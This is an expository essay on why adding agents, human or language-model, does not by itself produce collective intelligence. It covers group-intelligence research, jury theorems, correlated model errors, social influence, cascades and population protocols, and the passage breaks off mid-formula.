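# Why adding agents does not by itself produce collective intelligence

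## The claim, its terms and its premises

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than a stated benchmark, such as its average or best member. Psychologists study it in teams, biologists in ant colonies and, more recently, computer scientists in populations of language-model agents. The claim examined here is that adding members does not by itself make a group think or act better, because members with limited memory come to hold incompatible beliefs about the situation, and someone has to reconcile them. This claim is more cautious than many people's expectation that such groups become more capable as they grow.

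Suppose four agents are planning a one-day workshop. They share a six-line plan (date, hall, guest list, lunches, train tickets, budget), and each can keep only three facts in mind at a time. The first learns that the speaker can come only on Friday and changes the date from Thursday to Friday. The second read the plan an hour earlier, still has Thursday in mind, and books the hall for that day. The third knows that the hall seats sixty and cuts the guest list to sixty. The fourth remembers eighty registrations and orders eighty lunches. The plan now has a Friday workshop in a hall booked for Thursday, with twenty lunches too many. Each edit was right given what the agent had in mind at the time. A fifth agent handling the train tickets would add one more line that has to fit the date, and would fix nothing unless it happened to compare the date with the hall booking.

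The agents could find both errors, since comparing two lines takes only two facts, well within their memory. But six lines make fifteen pairs, and someone has to check them all and recheck the affected pairs after each edit.

### Terms

An agent is anything that takes in information, keeps some state and acts, such as an ant, a person, a processor or a running copy of a language model. Its state is what it currently treats as true, including its plan. Limited memory means that an agent can keep and use only so much information. For a language model, the main limit is the context window, the text it can take into account at once, which designers extend with notes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where language-model agents use computers and a shared chat to pursue a set goal. After 40 actions, an agent has to stop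 and decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. If the summary omits a detail, that agent no longer acts on it, though other agents may still do so.

A complex adaptive system consists of many agents that change their behaviour in response to one another and to results. Markets and ant colonies are standard examples. An observer can learn rather little about such a system from knowing one part well, because much of what each part does depends on what the others have just done.

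Coherence is the degree to which the members' states are compatible and their actions serve one course of action. Agreement means that all or nearly all members hold the same state, whether or not it is correct. A group can easily have one without the other. If one planner knows only about the hall and another only about the lunches, they hold different states, but the plan can still be fully coherent. If all four planners believe the hall still needs booking and each books one, they agree completely, but their actions are not coherent because they end up with four halls.

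Collective intelligence needs more care, because authors use the phrase with different comparisons in mind. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* takes the average member as its yardstick: the group should outdo the mean of its individuals on the same tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, ask for more. They write $f_i(x)$ for what agent $i$ produces alone on problem $x$, and $g$ for what the group produces under an interaction structure $\mathcal{I}$, and they speak of collective intelligence only when

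$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x),$$

that is, when the group beats its best member. Neither test takes account of cost. Ten agents use roughly ten times the computation of one, so a third comparison sets the group against a single agent with the same resources. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, builds this in by giving the rival system the same number of model calls as the group.

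A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose three agents score 50, 60 and 82 out of 100 when they work alone, an average of 64. If they score 75 together, they beat their average member but lose to their best one, and anybody who could identify the best member in advance would do better to use that agent alone. If they score 85, they beat the best member too, but that member might have reached 88 alone with three times the working time. Claims that multi-agent systems "work" or "fail" often differ only in which of these comparisons the speaker has in mind. The equal-resources test is usually the hardest for a group to pass, and the result can depend on how the agents use software tools. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*, reporting on work co-authored by Xin Liu, explains that when several agents split one computing budget,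 each has too little left to manage its tools, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one stream of memory.

### What psychologists have measured

The best-known measurements in people, reported in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), include none of these three comparisons. The study applied the method behind individual intelligence tests to groups. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, typically finds one factor that accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance. Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern. If they do, a group has a general ability of its own, called *c*.

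They ran two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, while the next factor accounted for 18 and 20 per cent. Each main analysis used five tasks, so each factor would account for about 20 per cent even if the scores were unrelated. A stricter extraction method, which counts only the variance the tasks share, put the first factor at 31 and 35 per cent.

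A group's *c* score predicted its checkers result well (a correlation of 0.52), but the members' own intelligence predicted *c* poorly. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the highest member's score, so each measure accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in *c* between groups. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not help to predict *c*. Groups had higher *c* scores when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower scores when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the subset who wore devices that recorded speaking turns). The proportion of women also correlated with *c* (0.23), largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. However, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many ordinary adults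 score near the maximum on that test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, later pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and the way a group works together predicted it better than the members' skill or the group's composition did. Woolley and Malone co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 one, so it is not an independent check.

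Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They mainly argued that the factor explains little of the variance on many of the individual tasks. The original table of correlations shows this pattern. In the first study of 2010, *c* correlated at 0.86 with group matrix puzzles but at only 0.38 with brainstorming, which leaves about 85 per cent of the variance in brainstorming unexplained. They also suspected two statistical artefacts. If a few groups hardly try, they do badly at everything, which makes all the tasks correlate with one another. The data are also nested, because individuals belong to groups, and this can inflate the same correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread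 the evidence on the tasks and that the data do not support the suspected artefacts, though they accepted the need for better measures.

The dispute has since narrowed but is not settled. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight independent samples with 857 groups and found that *c* correlates at 0.26 with performance on separate criterion tasks, about half the strength of the first checkers result. They also noted that most of the studies had not controlled for members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* summarises another review, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles, while planning, creative work and conflict needed several. Woolley's own group has also refined its view. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found that three factors arranged in a hierarchy, for memory, attention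 and reasoning, best fit the pooled data from 22 studies.

This literature gives fairly good reason to think that how members interact matters at least as much as how clever they are, and that conclusion seems likely to hold even if the single factor does not. But *c* ranks groups against other groups, so a group with a high *c* may still do worse than its own best member. The pooled data also can't show what happens in a group of four hundred, because the groups in them average just under four people.

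### The argument

The case against relying on numbers has four premises.

1. Each agent holds only part of what the group knows.
2. Parts that nobody reconciles come to conflict.
3. Reconciling them takes work, and the work grows with the number of agents.
4. Pursuing one goal requires reconciled states.

If all four premises hold, adding agents is not enough to produce collective intelligence. New agents bring new parts that need to be reconciled, and adding the agents does not reconcile them.

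When a group's knowledge exceeds what one member can remember, each agent holds only part of it. This is less obvious for copies of one language model, which share everything they learned in training. But the copies differ in what they have read and done since, and in a long project that is most of what matters. In Han's experiments, a puzzle has twelve candidate answers and sixteen clue cards, each stating one constraint, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Several workers, each a small language model, see a few cards apiece and write down what the cards state. A fixed procedure checks each record against the card and merges the valid ones into a single table, which a final model uses to answer. Accuracy was 26 per cent with three workers and two cards each, 96 per cent with three workers and four cards each, and 100 per cent with four workers who together covered all sixteen cards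 exactly once. A model almost nine times as large, with the same number of calls but no such table, scored 58 percentage points lower than the small models with the table. Adding workers helped because somebody had dealt the cards to fill gaps in coverage and had written the rule for merging. Han adds that the advantage disappears when a stronger model can do the merging by itself.

People do not automatically pool what they know either. Han cites a review of 65 studies of "hidden profiles", tasks in which the decisive facts are spread among the group's members. Groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew, and they solved far fewer of the problems than groups with complete information.

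A Sudoku task described in Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* shows most clearly how unreconciled parts conflict. A group fills in a grid that has more than one solution. Two members can each work towards a different valid solution without making an error, and still produce a wrong grid together. *Context Lake* (2026), which proposes a class of data systems for agents, makes a more general claim. It argues that when agents share resources, their decisions either reinforce one another or interfere, and that they reinforce one another only where the information behind one decision is visible to the agents whose decisions it affects. This is an argument from design, not an experimental result, and it would be too strong if applied to all tasks. Woolley distinguishes three degrees of interdependence. In pooled work, people write separate chapters that an editor binds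 together. In sequential work, each person hands a piece to the next, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal work, nobody can trace the result back to any one contributor. Chapters on unrelated subjects can hardly contradict each other, so the premise that unreconciled parts conflict holds only to the degree that the parts depend on one another. It is weakest where parallelizability is high, meaning that agents can divide a task, work at the same time and combine the parts with little trouble.

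Coordination cost is the time and effort that go into dividing work, sharing information and resolving conflicts instead of into the task. In the workshop example it rises quickly, since twelve lines instead of six would make sixty-six pairs instead of fifteen. But checking every pair is the worst method. Aggregation, which combines separate answers by a fixed rule such as an average or a vote, takes only about as much effort per member in a large group as in a small one. The mix of members also affects coordination cost. Woolley reports that teams whose members had very different styles of thinking had trouble settling on a common strategy, and that moderately diverse teams had the highest collective intelligence. Coordination cost grows with the number of members, but it does not necessarily grow faster than what the newcomers contribute. The argument has most of its practical force in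 the cases where it does. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes one experiment in which mean accuracy rose up to 16 agents and declined beyond that.

The last premise concerns what a group needs in order to have a group goal, meaning an aim that explains what the group does and that the group returns to when disturbed. The review *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) draws on the literature on human groups to report that clear, shared goals align individual efforts, while vague or contested ones weaken coordination. It also notes that tens of thousands of people write and correct documents together on open platforms without central control. "Reconciled" therefore means that states are compatible, which requires neither identical states nor a manager. This is why the premise uses the word "coherence" rather than "agreement".

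The conclusion is compatible with large groups doing better than small ones, and it does not imply that any particular group will get worse as it grows. The most direct test of it so far was on MoltBook, a social platform with over two million language-model agents. Li and colleagues planted agents there, disguised as ordinary participants, to post tasks with known answers. Some tasks were very hard exam questions, others required finding information scattered across several contributions, and the simplest required only continuing a count. The platform's agents together did far worse on the hard questions than individual frontier models, and even the counting posts mostly got no reply. Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone.

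This result supports the conclusion but gives little support to the premises. The agents on MoltBook failed because they hardly read each other's posts, not because their states clashed. As Li and colleagues remark, agents that never read each other's output are in effect independent agents. When some agents on MoltBook did respond to a post with scattered information, they often combined the information correctly. An agent society whose members do engage with each other would be a much better test of the four premises, because it would show whether conflict appears.

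### The case for numbers

A serious counterargument is that differences in quantity sometimes become differences in kind. The classic statement of this idea is *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

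His main example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. It turns inside out some thirty billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and no one has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about forty atoms, spirals one way and never flips. In a large crystal the atoms can settle into one of two equally good orientations, and no thermal or quantum force could reverse the whole crystal within anything like the age of the universe. Physicists call this broken symmetry, meaning that the large object has a definite orientation even though the laws favour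 neither. Rigidity and superconductivity are likewise absent from a description of two or three atoms, but appear when there are enough atoms together.

The atoms in a crystal line up because each responds to the forces around it. No atom keeps a record of the whole or compares itself with every other atom. This is a difficulty for the premise about cost, because order spreads without every pair being checked. If atoms can do this, the four premises may underrate what adding agents contributes.

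Anderson's own details limit how far this idea applies, though. The order arises because the parts have lower energy when they keep fixed relationships with each other. Without such interactions, adding parts does not produce order. Sugar that a chemist makes near thermal equilibrium, for example, contains on average as many left-handed as right-handed molecules. The parts of the crystal do end up in agreement, but either orientation would have served equally well, so there was no problem to solve. Anderson also warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biology and culture.

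Living systems are a harder case because they do solve problems. An ant remembers little, but colonies find short routes to food using scent trails, which keep a record outside any one ant. A single neuron holds almost nothing of what a brain knows. *AGIs as collectives* similarly traces humanity's power to the cultural evolution of millions of people, which made the collective far more intelligent than any member. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, list earlier work in which pairs of language models gave more accurate answers after debating and small groups reached goals better by dividing the labour.

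More memory per member may not always help. Nautilus' *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn* describes a model in which many agents jointly steer towards a target, each choosing its moves based on the past outcomes it remembers. The group did best when agents remembered an intermediate number of outcomes. When they remembered only one or two, too many of them reacted alike and the collective zigzagged. When they remembered seven or more, they kept their strategies and treated a run of failures as an exception, so the collective was slow to correct itself. This result is consistent with the four premises, which don't state that larger memories cure the problem, but it counts against giving every agent a longer context window as a simple remedy.

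Ants and neurons have little memory individually but form capable wholes, so the argument can claim only that in every such case something besides the number of members reconciles their contributions, such as a trail, a pattern of connections or a rule for counting votes. This claim risks becoming true by definition, because one can always credit a group's success to something other than its size. It has content only if one can name the mechanism beforehand and say what it requires as the group grows. This can be done precisely for some mechanisms, the simplest of which is to have members answer separately and count their answers.

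## When averaging and voting make larger groups more accurate

Voting by secret ballot is the strongest case for adding members to a group. The result can be more accurate than any of the voters, and it can become more accurate as the group grows, even though members who disagreed before the count still disagree after it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the members' chances of being right are independent. For an odd number of members $n$, the majority is then right with probability

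$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up right.

If each member of a group of three is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With the same individual accuracy, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. If members are right only 40 per cent of the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2 per cent of the time.

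This reversal is less likely when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be split among them. If 40 per cent of a group gives the right figure and no wrong figure attracts more than 10 per cent, the right figure wins even though most members missed it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting among language models can succeed in this way on open-ended reasoning problems, where there are many ways to go wrong.

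Independence is the more troublesome assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still aren't independent, because the same things affect them all. Jurors, for example, have heard the same witnesses, use the same concepts, and may be sitting in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be wrong too.

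One can try to repair the theorem by considering separately each kind of case that the shared causes produce. Within one kind, the votes may well be independent. But some kinds will be the misleading ones, such as trials in which an honest-looking witness lies, and there most voters are wrong more often than right. The two assumptions therefore pull against each other, and a realistic case rarely satisfies both. Suppose members are right 70 per cent of the time on three quarters of all questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average is still 60 per cent, but the majority does much worse than Condorcet's formula would suggest:

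| Members voting | Each right 60% of the time on every question | Each right 40% of the time on every question | Each right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In the last column, a large group gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so adding members improves accuracy, but never beyond 75 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore accepts that larger groups tend to be more reliable but rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible.

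### What shared errors cost

For averages there is an exact formula. Suppose $n$ members estimate a quantity, each member's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $n$ terms of size $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

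Only the second part shrinks as members join. Suppose the typical error of one member is 30 units. If 100 members err independently, the typical error of their average is 3. If their errors correlate at only 0.1, the variance is $0.109\,s^2$ and the typical error is 9.9, about the same as for nine independent members. With a million members it would still be 9.5. At this correlation, the average of a group of any size is no more accurate than that of ten independent members, and in general the limit is $1/r$ independent members.

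The benefit of a larger group therefore depends heavily on how large $r$ is in practice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. For human forecasters, the paper cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, an unlimited human crowd is equivalent to between three and ten independent forecasters, while the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2.

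*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong, leaving out other questions because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

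Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, since some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But shared errors harm a vote whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models failed to beat the group's best member, answering 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly against 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

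For very large groups of AI agents, the most important case is copies of one model, whose errors are even more correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities on four sets of questions. Across questions, errors in two answers from the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with between 0.37 and 0.60 for two different models. Averaging one model's repeated answers to a question removes their independent scatter but leaves the model's usual error on that question, which every copy repeats.

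Mixing models helps, but less than the number of model families might suggest. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from adding a checker from another family. Adding a second stage produced the largest gain, 10 percentage points, when its errors were least similar to those of the judge it replaced, and the smallest, 3 points, when they were most similar. That comparison covers only six set-ups, but it fits the theory. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result, that choosing the most accurate models produces the best group if their errors are independent but may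 not if the best models share their mistakes.

### How much disagreement is worth

If shared errors are the problem, a group should want members who err differently. An identity made popular by the social scientist Scott Page shows exactly how much their differences contribute. For estimates $x_i$ with average $\bar x$ and a true value $\theta$,

$$(\bar x-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

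The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose a jar holds 100 coins and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The guesses average 110, and their squared distances from that average are 900, 0 and 900, so the diversity is 600. The group's squared error is 700 − 600 = 100, which matches an average guess that is ten coins off.

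A group can lose diversity without becoming less accurate if its members' average squared error falls by the same amount. Suppose the three people talk and change their guesses to 104, 110 and 116. The diversity falls from 600 to 24, but their average squared error falls from 700 to 124, so the group is still ten coins off. Recruiting people with wild guesses does not by itself make a group more accurate either, because their guesses raise the average squared error as well as the diversity.

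Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a bolder claim about groups that search for solutions instead of averaging estimates. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle and each has a random value. Each agent has an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries the steps in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps improves on its current point. There are 6,840 possible agents. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one stopped. Ten agents picked at random did better than the ten that performed best alone.

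The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The ten best agents she lists had only ten different step lengths between them, and several used the same three numbers in a different order, while ten random agents had nineteen of the possible twenty. When one of the best agents gets stuck, the others tend to be stuck at the same point, but a random group usually has a step that leads somewhere better.

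Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which was Thompson's main target. It assumes that every agent sometimes fails when working alone, that some agent can improve on any point except the best one, that there is a single best agent, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will contain every kind of agent and always succeed. An equally large group of top performers will consist entirely of copies of the best agent, and will sometimes fail. Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, and that it is false as published unless every point has a different value. The theorem also does not apply to hiring, since employers do not choose among thousands of identical copies of each applicant. Thompson then built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and found that they did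 worse than the median random group.

This criticism of the theorem seems right, although the point about clones has less force for language models, which do come in copies, even if their answers vary from run to run. The mechanism in the simulation is easier to defend. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that different tools can achieve more in combination than separately. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that this should favour a random group over experts when the problem has many local optima and many possible search methods. On easier problems the best methods are similar, but this does little harm. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more sceptical. After a replication, it concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa)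 in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for hard technical problems.

Hong and Page's agents also have an advantage that few real groups share. They all work on one current solution and agree on which of two solutions is better, so the model rules out incompatible states from the start.

### When members see each other's answers

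Real people rarely answer in isolation. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people learn others' estimates. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the correct answer. Depending on the question, they saw between answers either the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

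After the students saw other estimates, the range of their own estimates became much narrower, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value was now closer to the edge of the range, so an outsider who used the range as a guide would be misled more often. The students also became more confident.

The study's title somewhat overstates this result, because the group's error did not rise and if anything fell slightly. By the diversity identity, if a group's error stays the same while its diversity shrinks, its members are on average closer to the truth. The group did lose the useful information in its disagreement.

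The choice of average also mattered a lot. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such guesses by averaging logarithms, was 132. Across all questions, the ordinary average was more accurate than an individual's first estimate only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the geometric mean.

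Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can make a group more accurate. They ran 13 trials with groups of 40 people, who estimated things like the calories in a meal or the number of coins in a photograph. Each person answered once alone and then revised twice. In the decentralised groups, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours before revising. In the centralised groups, one person saw the average of everyone else's answers, and the others saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

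In the decentralised groups, the error of the average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. In the control groups it barely changed (0.69 to 0.68). The decentralised groups improved because, among people whose estimates were equally far from their neighbours' estimates, those with larger errors revised more, which moved the average towards the more accurate estimates. In the centralised groups, the change depended on the central person's estimate. When it lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and otherwise it rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing a good central person would have been hard, since accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on the next.

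*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) largely reconciles the two results by reanalysing four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in total. Decentralised influence produced smaller errors when the initial estimates clustered symmetrically, but centralised influence did better when a few people guessed far too high. In a centralised network, someone who makes an extreme guess is unlikely to be the person at the centre, so that guess loses weight.

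The members of all these groups answered at the same time. If members answer one after another and see only the earlier choices, adding more of them can stop improving accuracy almost immediately. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this in 1992 as an information cascade. Suppose each member gets a private hint that favours option A or option B and is right 60 per cent of the time. A member whose evidence is evenly balanced follows the private hint.

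1. The first member has a hint for A and chooses A.
2. The second also has a hint for A and chooses A.
3. The third has a hint for B. But the first two choices reveal two hints for A, which outweigh it, so the third chooses A.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A with either hint, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in exactly the third's position and chooses A as well, and so does everyone after.

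Each member has reasoned correctly, but from the third onwards their choices reveal nothing about their private hints. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third member is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair whose hints agree. Both hints are right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so the cascade settles on the right option 0.36/0.52, or about 69 per cent, of the time. A thousand members choosing in sequence are about as reliable as five voting separately, who are right 68 per cent of the time.

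Real sequences are more complicated because people can explain their reasons as well as reveal their choices. *A normative theory of luck* adds that conformity often spreads through local connections, so a crowd can be wise as a whole even when parts of it are foolish. In the worked case, an easy remedy is to collect the answers before anybody sees them.

### Why a vote cannot write a plan

The discussion so far concerns questions that each member can answer completely, such as whether someone is guilty or how many coins there are. But the parts of a plan have to fit together. In the workshop example, the hall seats sixty and eighty people have registered. If two agents want sixty lunches and two want eighty, the average is seventy, which matches neither the hall's capacity nor the number of people registered. Voting on each part separately can also produce a plan that doesn't fit together,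 because one majority can choose Friday while a different majority chooses a hall that is free only on Thursday.

The group could vote on whole plans instead, but someone would first have to fit all the parts together, which limited memory makes difficult. Members who work separately will also hardly ever propose the same plan, since six lines with five options each allow 15,625 possible plans. Keeping the best of many attempts avoids this disagreement, as long as someone can recognise the best.

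Experiments suggest that working separately has limits when problems are complex. *The more the merrier?* studied groups whose members work alone on problems with many interacting choices, where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right, and found that larger groups might not be preferable. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested people who solve a problem separately against people who each build on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the individuals' skill and the problem's complexity. Each person in a chain can change one part of the existing solution to suit another, which no rule for counting finished answers can do.

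## What agents with little memory can settle together

Computer scientists have worked out exactly what a group can do when each member can remember only a few facts, and a simple majority vote is well within its abilities. This holds even though the group may have nobody who can collect the answers and hold the total, as somebody does in an ordinary vote. The argument's first premise, that each agent holds only part of what the group knows, therefore does not rule out a majority vote.

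### Finding a majority without a counter

The standard model of agents with little memory is the population protocol, which dates from 2004. In *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues define it as a group of agents that each have a fixed number of possible states, however large the group is. Agents meet in pairs they do not choose, and one shared rule determines how the two change state. They do not know the size of the group, and they cannot tell whether they have met a particular agent before, because a fixed number of states is too few to give every agent in a large group a distinct name. The meetings only have to be fair, meaning that if a situation always remains possible, it must eventually occur. Random meetings meet this condition.

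Four states are enough to find a majority. A and B are active supporters of the two options, while a and b are passive agents that report A or B as their current answer. Three kinds of meeting change something:

- A + B → a + b: two active opponents cancel out, and both become passive.
- A + b → A + a: an active A converts a passive agent.
- B + a → B + b: an active B does the same for its side.

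Suppose three of five agents start with A and two with B.

| Agents that meet | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | A | A | B | B |
| 3 and 4 | A | A | a | b | B |
| 3 and 5 | A | A | b | b | B |
| 2 and 5 | A | a | b | b | b |
| 1 and 3 | A | a | a | b | b |
| 1 and 4 | A | a | a | a | b |
| 1 and 5 | A | a | a | a | a |

After the second and third meetings, three of the five agents report the wrong answer. The group recovers because active opponents become passive only in pairs, so there is always one more active A than active B. When no active B is left, one active A remains, and nothing can convert it. No agent stores this difference of 1, which can be computed only from the states of all five. No agent learns that the vote is over either, because a passive agent's state is the same whether or not another meeting will convert it.

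If the vote is tied, all the active agents cancel out and the passive ones may go on disagreeing. *Population Protocols over Ordered Agents* (Blondin, Cadilhac and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth rule, a + b → b + b, so that a tie counts as "no majority for A".

Mertzios, Nikoletseas and colleagues (2014) proved in *Determining Majority in Networks with Local Interactions and very Small Local Memory* that no rule with three states per agent can always identify the majority. With three states for two possible answers, at least one answer, say "red", has only one state to express it. A group with three red votes and two green ones must then end with all five agents in that state, and so must a group with four red votes and one green. Now suppose each group also had two more green voters from the start, who have not met anyone yet. Green leads by four to three in the first group, and red leads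 by four to three in the second. But the seven agents are in the same states in both groups, so the rule must fail in one of them.

Agents with only two states can copy whomever they meet until they all agree. According to *Convergence Speed of Binary Interval Consensus* (Draief and Vojnović, 2012), if every agent can meet every other, the probability that they agree on the wrong answer equals the minority's share of the votes. A 40 per cent minority therefore wins 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the group's size. With one more bit of memory per agent, the group always agrees on the right answer.

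### Which questions such agents can answer

Angluin and colleagues also proved which questions these populations can answer with certainty when any two agents can meet. These are the semilinear questions, which are about how many agents started in each state and require only addition, comparison and remainders after division by a fixed number. Adding agents does not make any other questions answerable. Agents can find out whether A has more than twice as many supporters as B, whether at least ten members have noticed a fault, or whether the group has an odd number of members. They cannot find out whether the number of A's supporters is the square of the number of B's, because that requires multiplying a count by itself.

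The way agents communicate affects which questions they can answer. In the standard model, both agents in a meeting can change state. If one agent reads the other's state and only the reader can change state, Angluin and colleagues show that the group can count only up to a fixed limit. It can still tell whether ten members have noticed a fault, but it cannot find the majority in groups of every size. If what an agent reads may also be out of date, the group can only detect whether each starting state is present.

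Giving agents a fixed order, by contrast, lets them answer more questions. Suppose that agents stand in a line and the rule can depend on whether two of them are next to each other. Blondin and colleagues show that the agents can then answer every question that a computer able to guess and check could answer with memory proportional to the number of agents. This works even if only one agent changes state at each meeting. The agents' small memories act together as one large memory, which grows with each new agent. This benefit of adding agents depends on the order, since without it even a million agents with the same states can answer only semilinear questions.

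### Close votes take long

A group that is certain to find the majority may need a very long time to do so. Draief and Vojnović calculated how long it takes, on average, until the losing side has no active supporters left. Let one unit of time be the period in which each agent has one meeting on average. If $x$ of $n$ agents start on the winning side and $y$ on the losing side, the expected time is

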